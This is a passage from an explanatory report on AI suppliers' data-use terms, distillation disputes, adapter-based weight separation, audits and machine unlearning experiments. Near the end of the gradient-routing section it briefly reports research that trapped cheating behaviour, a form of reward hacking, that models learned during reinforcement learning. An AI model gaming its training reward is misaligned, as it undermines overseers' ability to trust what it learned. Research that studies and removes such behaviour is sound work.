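He also recounts a dispute over the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on it with tools that included OpenAI's Codex. When OpenAI announced its own solution in September 2026, it said it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use had helped improve its models. Two days later, after an internal review, it ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts, through training or otherwise. If the review was right, OpenAI broke no promise. But the company needed an investigation to find out whether one user's work had reached its training data, and an ordinary customer could not have done one.

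### When laboratories forbid others to learn

The same companies restrict customers from using their models to develop other models. Anthropic bars customers from using its services to build a competing product, "including to train competing AI models". OpenAI bans the use of outputs to develop models that compete with its own products, except to fine-tune OpenAI's models or to develop programs that classify data and stay within the customer's business. Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) went further and prohibited using the services to develop any machine learning model.

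These bans can stop a customer from recovering its own knowledge. If the manufacturer can't export a tuned assistant, it could put thousands of questions to the assistant and train a new supplier's model on the answers. This technique, called distillation, may be the cheapest way to transfer what the assistant learned. OpenAI's exception would cover a program that sorts vibration readings into safe and dangerous and is used only in the manufacturer's factories. But a new conversational assistant might count as a competing model, even though the manufacturer owns every answer used to train it. A customer that pays for fine-tuning should therefore negotiate an exemption for its own tuned model.

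The public disputes involve extraction on a much larger scale. OpenAI alleges that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model, released in January 2025, partly by distilling ChatGPT's outputs. Mondaq reports that in February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy office worker could reach in a few months, so a per-account limit would not have stopped it. In April the White House's science office accused China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models.

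American companies also distill competitors' models. Elon Musk, testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. He called it standard practice to use other AIs to "validate" one's own. Validation, which means comparing one model's answers with another's, is a legitimate part of development and does not necessarily change any weights. OpenAI may be unable to tell validation from distillation, because both involve sending many structured questions and saving the answers. Only xAI's internal records would show whether it used the answers for training.

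A laboratory could sue a distiller for breach of contract or under trade secret law, though trade secret law normally permits reverse engineering. A Mondaq article suggests that *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020) could help with a trade secret claim. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes in four days from a public website. The appeal judges held that taking so much by machine could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. The comparison is imperfect because Compulife's database already existed, while a model generates its answers only when the distiller asks.

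Enforcement is hardest against a company abroad. The laboratory has to show who was behind the fraudulent accounts, since the company it suspects may never have accepted the terms in its own name. The training records are in another country, where an arbitrator in San Francisco has little practical power to obtain them. American trade secret law can reach foreign conduct if some act furthering it took place in the United States, and queries to American servers might qualify. But a court can't recall weights that the company has already published. Mondaq doubts that the law could easily reach a start-up that builds on such weights without knowing where they came from. In practice, laboratories depend mostly on closing accounts and on political pressure.

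### Enforcing the terms

The table sets out how each term would fare in a dispute.

| Term | How a breach could come to light | What the injured side could get | Who can obtain the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on customer content | Planted markers, or access to training records | An order to stop, and usually capped damages | Almost any business customer of a large laboratory |
| No use to "improve" the service | Leaks or internal records; answers rarely show it | The same, with a loss that is harder to value | Customers able to negotiate the definition |
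| Sole use of a tuned model | The supplier's access logs | An order to switch off one identifiable model | Standard at large laboratories |
| Deletion of files at the end | An audit or a leak | An order to delete | Standard |
| Return of the knowledge layer | The customer can check what arrives, but not what the supplier kept | An order to hand over named items | Customers that negotiate before signing |
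| Residuals limited to human memory | As for training | The loss of one of the supplier's defences | Customers that negotiate before signing |
| Ban on distillation | The laboratory sees unusual queries, but not the rival's training | Closed accounts, and damages from a defendant it can reach | The laboratory, which writes the terms |

Audit rights cover less than customers may assume. OpenAI gives customers an independent auditor's report once a year, but the report covers security controls, not the contents of training runs. OpenAI's data processing addendum (OpenAI, 2025) also allows one inspection a year at the customer's expense, but the addendum covers only personal data. Removing the technicians' names from the manufacturer's failure logs protects the technicians, but it also leaves the logs with no personal data and therefore outside the manufacturer's right to inspect.

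A better clause would require the supplier to keep the data manifest and cleaning programs for every training run and let an independent auditor check them for the customer's records. Dinneen and Vagle also favour outside audits, and point out that the EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, though this is for regulators.

Without an audit, the customer can plant markers. Suppose the manufacturer invents a pump and picks its fault code at random from a thousand possible codes. It mentions the pump and the code in a few dozen differently worded messages to the assistant. Months later it tests a new version of the model. If the model never trained on the messages, the chance that it ranks the planted code as the likeliest of the thousand is

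$$\frac{1}{1000}$$

and the chance that it does so for two separately invented pumps is one in a million. Because the manufacturer drew the code at random, it does not need to find comparable control texts, as it would when testing for memorised reports.

A model that has seen a code once may favour it only slightly, so the manufacturer has to repeat it. Many commercial services show answers but not probabilities, so weak traces would go unnoticed. The manufacturer must test from an unconnected account, or the assistant may look the code up in its stored notes. A supplier that filters out odd strings before training would remove the marker but might keep the useful knowledge. OpenAI's terms prohibit attempts to extract its models, so the manufacturer should ask a modest number of questions. The pump must be imaginary, because a false limit for a real pump could injure somebody.

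### What a breach would cost

Even a proven breach may cost the supplier little. Let $B$ be the supplier's gain from breaking the promise, $q$ the chance that the customer can prove it, $D$ the damages and $R$ the business that the supplier would lose from the publicity. A supplier interested only in money will keep its promise if

$$q(D + R) \ge B$$

Suppose the manufacturer pays $300,000 a year, the contract caps damages at that amount, the supplier would gain $2 million by breaking its promise, and the chance of proving the breach is 10%. To deter the breach, damages plus the loss from publicity ($D + R$) would have to reach $20 million, so publicity would have to cost the supplier $19.7 million. A laboratory with thousands of business customers could easily lose more than that. A small software supplier whose customers rarely talk to each other might lose less, so its promise deserves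 less trust even if the wording is identical.

Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and limit each side's liability to the past year's fees. The only exception is for Anthropic's duties to cover certain third-party claims. OpenAI's terms let a customer claim lost profits for a breach of confidentiality, up to a year's payments, and lift the limit for wilful misconduct, which might well include deliberately training on a customer's files.

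California law governs both contracts for most customers outside Europe, and it restricts these caps. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury but can limit them for a pure breach of contract. A customer therefore has good reason to claim trade secret misappropriation as well as breach, because the duty not to steal secrets exists independently of the contract.

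Anthropic's cap on liability protects both parties, so a customer that trained a rival model on Claude's outputs could argue that it owes Anthropic no more in contract damages than a year of its own fees. Companies that opened accounts fraudulently would have a much weaker claim to that protection.

Anthropic and OpenAI both send most disputes to private arbitration, where parties usually get less access to each other's records than in court. This seriously disadvantages a customer whose proof is in the supplier's training logs. However, Anthropic's terms do not limit requests for court orders, and OpenAI's terms exempt requests for orders to stop infringement of intellectual property, which they define to include trade secrets. If the supplier has already trained the secret into shared weights, Dinneen and Vagle think a judge is unlikely to order the whole model deleted and might require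 a royalty instead.

### Who can get better terms

The US government has obtained stronger terms than ordinary customers. In the version of its agreement that the government's purchasing agency approved in April 2026, OpenAI promises not to use Customer Content to improve its services, to train any models except for the customer's own benefit, "or otherwise for commercial advantage". That last phrase would cover much of what worries Dinneen and Vagle, including tests and product planning. Material changes need both parties' signatures. The confidentiality clause expressly survives the end of the contract, whereas OpenAI's standard text of May 2025 leaves confidentiality off its list of surviving clauses.

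A mid-sized manufacturer can ask for the same wording, and OpenAI has shown it can accept such terms by agreeing to the government's version. But most customers do not know what terms others have negotiated, while the laboratory knows them all. Dinneen and Vagle propose letting companies share their data-protection terms without risking an antitrust claim. They write that laboratories have tended to offer better protection once customers learned that others had it.

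Competition law would not help much against a laboratory that made access conditional on the right to train. Dinneen and Vagle explain that American antitrust law targets the exclusion of rivals and mostly leaves companies free to drive hard bargains with customers. European law does prohibit exploitation. When the European Commission investigated Amazon for using its sellers' private sales data to compete with them, Amazon promised to stop, and the EU later wrote that commitment into its Digital Markets Act. But the Commission has not listed AI services among those the Act regulates.

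Consumer protection law may limit a company's ability to quietly change its terms. According to PYMNTS, the Federal Trade Commission warned in 2024 that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it collects data under one set of privacy promises and then rewrites them to allow AI training.

Dinneen and Vagle also suggest copying a rule from American telecommunications. A telephone company inevitably learns whom its customers call and when, and it may not use that knowledge for its own marketing or other lines of business without their consent. A similar duty for AI suppliers would cover what they infer from a customer's use as well as what the customer types, and it would protect the manufacturer without any negotiation.

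## Keeping a customer's knowledge in separate weights

A supplier that promises not to train its shared model on a customer's data can also train a separate set of weights on that data and delete them when the customer leaves. This is called weight segregation.

### How an adapter works

Most adapters use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in *LoRA* (2021). Much of a language model consists of matrices, which are grids of weights. A layer takes in a list of numbers $x$ and multiplies it by a matrix $W$. Ordinary fine-tuning changes $W$ itself. LoRA leaves $W$ alone and adds a correction made from two much thinner matrices, $A$ and $B$:

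$$h = Wx + BAx$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains $4{,}096^2 \approx 16.8$ million weights. At a rank of 16, $A$ is $16 \times 4{,}096$ and $B$ is $4{,}096 \times 16$, so together they contain $2 \times 16 \times 4{,}096 = 131{,}072$ weights, 0.8% as many as $W$. The product $BA$ has the same shape as $W$, but it can express only a limited range of changes. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a new task needs only a limited change, and in their tests LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning or better.

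Training starts with $B$ full of zeros, so at first the adapter has no effect. Training then updates only $A$ and $B$. If the supplier deletes them and nobody has updated $W$, the layer computes $Wx$ exactly as it did before the customer arrived. The supplier gets the same result as if it had retrained without the customer's records.

Deleting $BA$ also removes more than trade secret law would require. Under the employee test, the supplier would have to give up the playbook and the failure threshold but could keep its improved general skill at diagnosis. All three are in $BA$, so the supplier loses them together.

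### Adapters in commercial and military services

Cloud companies run thousands of specialised models as adapters on one shared base, according to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey. Google Cloud's *Adaptation of Large Foundation Models* (2023) describes how this worked on its Vertex AI service in July 2023. The training job loaded the frozen base model and the customer's examples, then saved the adapter in storage reserved for that customer. When the customer sent a question, the service passed it to the base model with the adapter, which the model used for that request only. Google said that this process did not modify the model or store the request. Customers could delete their adapters at any time.

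Microsoft makes similar commitments for the OpenAI models it hosts. Only the customer whose data tuned a model can use it, and that customer can delete it.

To delete an adapter fully, a supplier must delete every copy. Google's training jobs also produced temporary checkpoints, which the system deleted automatically within 30 days. When Microsoft announced a cheaper way to run fine-tuned models, it warned that it might store the custom weights outside the customer's chosen region while the models were answering questions. Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a page of developer documentation, describes an option to use a customer-managed key to encrypt everything a tuning job creates. If a departing customer destroys the key, all the encrypted copies become unreadable, including any that the supplier has forgotten, but any copy already decrypted stays readable.

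The American military wants a stricter form of separation. Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* describes a plan to train separate copies of commercial models inside a secure data centre. The Pentagon would own the data, and AI company employees with security clearances would see it only in rare cases. The Decoder adds that the Pentagon would first test the models on unclassified material. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September 2026 officials were discussing early deployments of advanced models tuned for the military. Such tuning need not involve classified data. For sensitive but unclassified work, the military's version of ChatGPT keeps data in its own environment and does not train on it, according to Fortune (2026).

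A separate copy shared by the whole department protects the department's secrets from outsiders but not from its own staff. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that if everyone used the same model, people could get information above their clearance. The manufacturer would have this problem on a smaller scale if contractors used the same adapter as its senior engineers.

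### A joint model that contributors can leave

With one adapter per customer, no customer benefits from another's data. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) tried to combine separate weights in one model while letting each contributor withdraw.

The researchers started with a public model of 7 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens of general web text. Each data owner copies this model's feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time. The owner trains the copy on its own data while the original blocks run beside it, with all the other weights frozen. The trained copy becomes the owner's module. Because every owner trains alongside the same frozen model, the modules tend to work together later, although no two were trained together. When the researchers left this step out of a smaller test, the average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

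To merge the modules, the researchers put them side by side in one model. A component called a router chooses the best four for each token at each layer and adds up their outputs:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top 4}} w_i\, M_i(x), \qquad w_i \propto e^{\,r_i \cdot x}$$

Here $M_i$ is module $i$, and $r_i$ is a list of numbers that indicates which inputs suit it. Each $r_i$ starts as the average embedding of a sample of the owner's documents, and the owner then trains it along with the module. An owner can join without anyone retraining the other modules. If an owner leaves, the operator deletes $M_i$ and $r_i$, and the other modules don't depend on them.

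The final model had the public module and seven others. The table compares its scores with those of the public model and of ordinary models that the researchers had trained further on a single dataset.

| Test | Public model | Trained further on one dataset | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 (mathematics) | 48.5 |
| Coding | 1.1 | 21.0 (code) | 17.2 |
| Writing news | 76.0 | 77.7 (news) | 80.7 |
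| Writing poems | 47.8 | 67.5 (creative writing) | 62.2 |
| General knowledge | 55.9 | 56.5 (educational text) | 60.4 |
| Average of all tests | 42.4 | 29.5 to 41.8 | 52.4 |

The average rose by about 24%, less than the 41% that Shi and colleagues give in their summary. The joint model was somewhat less skilled than specialist models in their own fields but much broader. A model trained further only on news, for example, scored zero on coding. Removing the news module made the joint model worse at writing news but left its performance on unrelated tasks about the same.

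The researchers got their best scores by tuning the router after merging, using public text chosen to resemble each owner's private data. This tuning adjusts every $r_i$ while all the modules are present, so removing an owner's module may still leave a slight trace of it in how the router treats the others. The operator can avoid this by going back to the untuned router, which averaged 51.3, compared with 52.4 for the tuned one.

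FlexOlmo's data owners were also imaginary. The researchers assembled all seven private datasets themselves from sources such as Reddit and digitised textbooks, so no one had to negotiate or risk a trade secret.

### What a shared module gives away

An owner that contributes a module keeps its documents but hands over weights trained on them. Shi and colleagues tested how much of the text an outsider could recover. For each of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data, they gave the model the first 32 tokens and had it write the next 256 tokens ten times. They counted a document as extracted if any attempt was at least 90% similar to the original.

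The public model, which had never seen the mathematics data, produced 0.1% of the documents, presumably because some continuations are predictable. An ordinary model trained further on the data produced 1.6%. FlexOlmo with the mathematics module produced 0.7%, or about 70 documents, of which perhaps 60 came from the module. The researchers chose the mathematics data because it was the smallest set and they had trained on it three times, which should make leaks more likely.

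This is only limited reassurance for the manufacturer, because the test detects only recited text. Shi and colleagues advise owners of sensitive data to use differential privacy, a training method that adds noise to limit how much any single record can affect the weights. This would protect an unusual entry in one repair log, but it would do much less to protect a failure pattern that appears in hundreds of logs, because removing any one log would leave the pattern intact.

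The router also reveals something about an owner's private data. *MetaMoE* (2026) points out that FlexOlmo shares the average embedding of that data, and proposes mixing it with an average from public data. An average embedding would not reveal a threshold, but a competitor could use it to learn what kind of equipment the records describe.

Withdrawal also depends on who has the model's weights. The Allen Institute published the finished model, so anyone who downloaded it can keep using every module. A company that wants to be able to withdraw its module should therefore contribute only to a joint model whose operator keeps the weights private.

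### Steering knowledge into removable weights

Adapters and FlexOlmo modules work when the customer's data is separate from all other data. In practice the two can get mixed, as when a technician pastes half of the troubleshooting playbook into an ordinary support ticket, which the supplier then files with its general data.

*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a method that turned out to cope better with such mistakes. The developer trains one model on everything but decides, for each example, which weights may change. Call the shared weights $\theta_s$ and the removable ones $\theta_c$. When an example carries the customer's label, the program updates only the removable weights:

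$$\theta_c \leftarrow \theta_c - \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_c} L, \qquad \theta_s \leftarrow \theta_s$$

After training, the developer sets $\theta_c$ to zero.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a version of this to remove biology from a model of 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer for biology. After they removed these, the model was worse at biology than models that were equally good at other subjects but had been trained without the biology articles. The method needed about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general ability. Restoring the lost knowledge took 92 million tokens of further training on biology, as many as for a model trained with the strictest filter and seven times as many as after an unlearning method applied to a finished model.

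They measured the effect of labelling mistakes on a model of 64 million weights trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. When they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without any restriction on which weights could change. After removal, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was

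$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%$$

The likely reason is that labelled examples had already made the reserved weights good at Spanish, so the unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed those weights too.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, came closer to the manufacturer's case. They gave a model of 800 million weights separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a rarely used programming language that stood in for a company's private code. A single training run produced a model that behaved much like five separately trained ones, with a fifth of the computation. The modules can be switched on in $2^4 = 16$ combinations, which would suit the Pentagon's problem with clearance levels. The results held up in models of up to 5 billion weights. When half the labels were missing, the model was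 still much weaker in the removed subjects than when those subjects were filtered out of the training data.

But the method still trains the shared weights on some of the customer's data. In the 800-million-weight model, each batch of specialist data had a 50% chance of updating the shared weights as well as its module. This helps the parts work together, and it may be acceptable to a developer who only wants to remove an ability from the model. A supplier that had promised never to train shared weights on the manufacturer's logs would break that promise with about half the batches.

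Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, froze the base model's weights and added two new sets, one of which can be removed, in models of up to 32 billion weights. They used the removable set to trap cheating behaviour during training and did not test it on secrets.

Gradient routing could in principle separate the manufacturer's threshold from general diagnostic skill, so that the supplier could keep the skill. Someone would first have to label the training data as secret or general, and Applied Predictive Technologies could not make that distinction in its own documents even for a court. Roland and colleagues also warn that a clean separation may be impossible where the knowledge to remove overlaps heavily with the knowledge to keep.

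### What separation costs

Adapters take up little storage. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 fully fine-tuned copies of GPT-3 would need about 35 terabytes, while one copy with 100 small adapters would need about 354 gigabytes. FlexOlmo's modules are much larger. It has 37 billion weights, 7 billion of them from the public model, which leaves about 4.3 billion for each of the seven added modules. A rank-16 adapter on all four attention matrices in each of the public model's 32 layers would have about 17 million weights. *FlexMoRE* (2026) therefore replaces some of the full-size modules with low-rank ones.

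Running many adapters at once is more demanding than storing them. In tests reported in *Scute* (2026), standard software took 36.7 milliseconds per token with one customer's adapter and 65.1 with sixteen, because the chip had to read each customer's weights separately. A new program, also called Scute, took 36.1 milliseconds with sixteen adapters of a type in which customers share a large block of random numbers and each has only a small set of its own. Demand is also uneven. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes a system that moves adapters between machines as demand changes and needs up to 50% fewer chips.

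Some ways of saving memory weaken the separation between customers. Adapters can share random numbers harmlessly, but some systems compress many customers' adapters by storing what they have in common only once. *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) warns that deriving this shared part from private adapters raises isolation concerns, and that the supplier must recompute it whenever a customer joins or leaves. The paper instead proposes training the shared part only on the supplier's public data. A customer whose adapter is described as separate should ask what the supplier calculated any shared part from.

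The larger drawback is that what a model learns from one customer never helps another. Suppose ten factories have each seen three failures of a rare type. The error in an estimate from $n$ failures shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so pooling all thirty would make it $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times smaller than one factory's. With strict separation, none of the ten gets this benefit. A joint model with withdrawable modules recovers part of it. In Shi and colleagues' smaller test with four datasets, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, against 51.5 for a similar model trained on all the data together. The pooled model needed twice as much computation. When limited to the same computation as FlexOlmo, it was trained on half the data and scored 46.3.

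Adding adapters together works less well. Roland and colleagues found that performance generally fell when they switched on more than one LoRA adapter at a time, while their own modules kept working together. The researchers do not have a clear explanation for this.

### How knowledge gets out anyway

Keeping a customer's knowledge in separate weights, such as an adapter, limits which weights one training run changes. The knowledge can still reach the shared model through the customer's logs and the adapter, both of which the supplier has, or through the supplier's staff.

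The supplier might use the logs to produce synthetic data by asking a model to write thousands of repair histories that resemble the manufacturer's but have different machines and dates. It could then train its next base model on them. The training data would include no original records, but if the invented histories were realistic, they would contain the failure pattern. Microsoft has a feature that stores customers' questions and the model's answers so that customers can build datasets for fine-tuning. Separate weights don't prevent Microsoft from training foundation models on this stored data, but it promises not to do so without permission.

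The supplier could also distil the adapted model into the base. *VeilTune* (2026) shows that this takes very little access. Its experiments cover three protocols designed to let one company fine-tune another's model without seeing the model, and in each the data owner could copy the adapter from the intermediate results it received. Two of the protocols revealed only the model's raw scores for possible next tokens, and a supplier that runs the adapter on its own machines can see far more. Customers' contracts should therefore forbid training on the adapted model's outputs as well as on the original records.

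A supplier can lose the separation between adapter and base model without meaning to. Engineers often add the adapter to the main matrix, $W' = W + BA$, because the model then runs without extra calculation. Hu and colleagues note that subtracting $BA$ recovers $W$. But if further training changes the merged model by $\Delta$, subtraction leaves $W + \Delta$, and $\Delta$ was calculated from weights that contained the customer's knowledge. Even without further training, rounding can leave tiny differences from $W$. The supplier should keep an untouched copy of $W$ and never use a merged model as the new base.

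The people who prepare the data and fix the model also learn from the data. Google Cloud said in 2023 that its staff needed a valid business reason to enter a customer's training area, and that it logged their requests. FlexOlmo goes further by letting owners train their modules on their own premises, without any outside engineer seeing their data.

Separation also creates a risk, because an adapter is a small file containing little besides the customer's knowledge, whereas a shared model mixes that knowledge with everyone else's. A thief who has both the adapter and the base model can compare answers with and without the adapter to see what the customer's data added. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) collects fifteen methods for testing whether a particular record was in an adapter's training data, and improves six of them by using the base model for comparison.

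### Checking that the base model has not changed

Customers mostly have to trust the supplier that the base weights stayed frozen. Customers that have turned off the storage of prompts for abuse monitoring can confirm the setting in Microsoft's management software, but the company's privacy page describes no equivalent check on the base weights.

A cryptographic hash could provide one. It turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, often 256 bits long. If one weight changes, the fingerprint changes, and the chance that two different files share a 256-bit fingerprint by accident is about $2^{-256}$. The supplier would give the manufacturer the base model's fingerprint when they sign the contract, and an auditor would calculate it again when the contract ends. If the supplier builds on a published model, the manufacturer can calculate the fingerprint itself from the public download.

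The fingerprint shows that a file is unchanged, but not that this file produced the answers. To show that as well, the supplier could run the model on processors that support remote attestation. The chip measures the software and weights as they load and signs the result with a key the operator cannot extract. The customer then compares the signed measurement with the agreed fingerprint. This means trusting the chip's maker and the measured software instead of the supplier's word.

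Neither check would catch a supplier that kept the manufacturer's base model frozen while training a new one for everybody else. The manufacturer would need the new model's data manifest, with fingerprints of every data file, the training program, and the starting and final weights. Secure hardware could sign the manifest during the run, so the supplier could not rewrite it after a dispute began. But cleaned logs would have different fingerprints from the manufacturer's originals, so an auditor would have to run the cleaning programs on the originals and look for the fingerprints of the results in the manifest. The auditor would still miss invented repair histories.

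If the hardware can't sign the record, an auditor could repeat parts of the training. Suppose the supplier saved 101 checkpoints, which divide the run into 100 stretches, and secretly used the manufacturer's records in five of them. The auditor picks 20 stretches at random, starts each from its saved checkpoint with the declared data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The chance of picking at least one of the five is

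$$1 - \frac{80 \times 79 \times 78 \times 77 \times 76}{100 \times 99 \times 98 \times 97 \times 96} \approx 68\%$$

at a fifth of the original computing cost. Training on the same data can give slightly different weights on different chips, so the auditor would need a tolerance, and a small amount of hidden data might fall within it. For a large base model, even a fifth of the cost would be too much for a single manufacturer, so customers would probably have to share an auditor.

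## Removing knowledge from a trained model: what unlearning experiments found

A supplier that kept the manufacturer's knowledge in an adapter can remove it by deleting a file. If the supplier instead trained its shared weights on the failure records, it has to change those weights until the model behaves as though it had never seen the records. Researchers call this machine unlearning. They call the data whose influence should be removed the forget set, and the data whose influence should be kept the retain set.

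Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data produce different weights. If $D$ is all the data, $D_f$ the forget set and $\mathcal{A}$ the training program, then $\mathcal{A}(D)$ stands for a whole range of possible models, some likelier than others. Unlearning is exact if the procedure $\mathcal{U}$ gives the same range, with the same likelihoods, as training without the forget set:

$$\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), D_f) \overset{d}{=} \mathcal{A}(D \setminus D_f)$$

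Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that two models can give the same answers to a list of questions without meeting the standard for exact unlearning. Approximate unlearning aims to get close to that standard. Some approximate methods, mostly for simpler models, come with a proof of how close they get, but those developers apply to language models usually have only test results.

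### Retraining one shard

Retraining from scratch is always exact but usually takes too much computation. In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues published an exact method that takes less, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The developer splits the data into $S$ shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers, for example by a vote. Within each shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves a checkpoint after each one. To delete a record, the developer retrains only that shard's model, starting from the last checkpoint before the record was added. A deletion therefore takes at most about $1/S$ of the original training computation, or 5% with 20 shards.

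The saving shrinks quickly when a customer wants many records deleted. If $K$ records landed in shards at random, the expected share of shards that need retraining is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^{K}$$

If 50 records are scattered at random across 20 shards, SISA would have to retrain about 92% of the shards on average to remove them. The manufacturer handed over twenty years of records, so SISA would help only if the supplier had put them all in one shard from the start, which would look much like FlexOlmo's removable modules.

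SISA lowers quality because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. The loss is small when a modest sample contains nearly everything there is to learn. It is larger for difficult tasks with many rare cases, such as a type of pump failure that each factory has seen only a few times, because each model may see too few examples. The loss is greater for language models than for most others because much of their ability comes from training one large model on a great deal of text. The developer would also have to run all $S$ models to answer each question.

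As Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, exact methods require a particular training process from the beginning, so a developer cannot add shards to an existing model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B. Exact methods also remove only the files that the developer finds. A stray copy of the troubleshooting playbook in a support ticket could be in another shard and survive the deletion.

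### Raising the error on purpose

Approximate methods start from the finished model and train it a little more. Ordinary training lowers the model's error, while most of these methods raise it on the forget set and hold it down on the retain set:

$$\min_\theta \; -L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the developer gives to keeping the rest of the model's knowledge. With $\lambda = 0$ the method is plain gradient ascent, which is very destructive. Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIL*, tested it on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned a set of private facts, some of which it was supposed to forget and some to keep. Gradient ascent removed 99% of the facts to be forgotten, but the model kept only 0.09% of the others. It kept 2.4% when the developers added a retain set of unrelated material, and 60% when the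 retain set was similar material. Kim and colleagues' method, which also freezes the weights that matter most to the retained facts, removed 91% of the facts to be forgotten and kept 85% of the others.

A supplier that wants to remove the manufacturer's thresholds from its model without ruining the product therefore needs to train the model on many other factories' maintenance records at the same time.

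Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, makes gradient ascent gentler. In its simplest form it multiplies the push on each forgotten answer by

$$w = \frac{2p}{p + p_0}$$

where $p$ is the probability the model now gives the answer and $p_0$ is the probability it gave before unlearning. The factor starts at 1, falls to 0.18 once the answer is ten times less likely than it was, and is nearly zero at a thousand times less likely. Gradient ascent would keep pushing and damage everything nearby.

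Another common method, RMU, works inside the network. When the model reads a text $x_f$ from the forget set, RMU trains it so that the internal signals $h$ at a chosen layer move towards a meaningless random direction $u$. When it reads a text $x_r$ from the retain set, the signals should stay as they were in the original model, $h_0$:

$$\lVert h(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \rVert^2$$

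Here $c$ sets the strength of the scrambling, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on leaving everything else unchanged. Xu and colleagues report that RMU lowered a model's scores on questions about biological and cyber weapons while mostly preserving its general knowledge.

### Invented authors, real news and books

To find out whether these methods work, researchers need to know how the model would have behaved if it had never been trained on the forget set. TOFU, a test from 2024, makes this practical. Its creators invented 200 authors, wrote 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned a model on all 4,000 pairs. The model can know about these fictional authors only from the fine-tuning. Researchers can therefore get a reference model by repeating that short run without the data on some of them.

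*K-Bench* (2026) describes how TOFU scores the result. For each question it measures how strongly the model prefers the true answer to false ones, and a statistical test checks whether these preferences are spread in the same way in the unlearned model and the reference. The test looks for the largest gap between two cumulative curves, and at the usual 5% level it notices a gap larger than about

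$$1.36\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of questions. TOFU's smallest version removes two authors, so $n = 40$ and a gap of up to 0.30 goes unnoticed. Removing twenty authors gives 400 questions and a limit of about 0.10. A pass on the small version is therefore weak evidence that the unlearned model matches the retrained one.

Newer methods do well on TOFU. *EvoMU* (2026) reports nearly complete forgetting of ten authors with little loss elsewhere. But TOFU's test questions are the same ones the model trained on, which may inflate the scores. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a toolkit for comparing methods, therefore adds paraphrased questions.

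MUSE, another widely used benchmark, is closer to a real dispute because the model has to forget news articles and books. It tests whether the model can still recite the text or answer questions about it, whether its behaviour reveals that it was trained on the text, and whether it keeps its other abilities. According to *EvoMU*, several methods made the model forget the books well only by badly damaging what it should have kept.

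How much a model appears to have forgotten also depends on the form of the question. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) tested several unlearning methods on facts about 200 famous people. One method, which trains the model to refuse, cut the probability of the right answer by 58% on direct questions, by 34% on fill-in-the-blank questions, and by only 5% on multiple-choice questions. An assistant treated this way might decline to state the manufacturer's vibration limit but still tell a rival's technician which of four readings is dangerous.

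### Removing one source and keeping what others teach

The employee test distinguishes knowledge particular to one source from knowledge that other sources would have taught much the same. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built the closest experimental equivalent in *DUSK*. They invented 120 professors and wrote five documents about them, each in a different style. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document also describes twelve who appear in no other. The team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on all five documents, then tried to remove one document with each of nine unlearning methods. An ideal method would remove the twelve professors unique to that document and keep the sixty that the other four also describe.

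The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how closely the model's answers match the right ones. The last column averages six standard tests of general ability.

| Model | Facts only in the removed document | Facts in all five documents | Facts only in the other four | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrained without the document | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
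| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |
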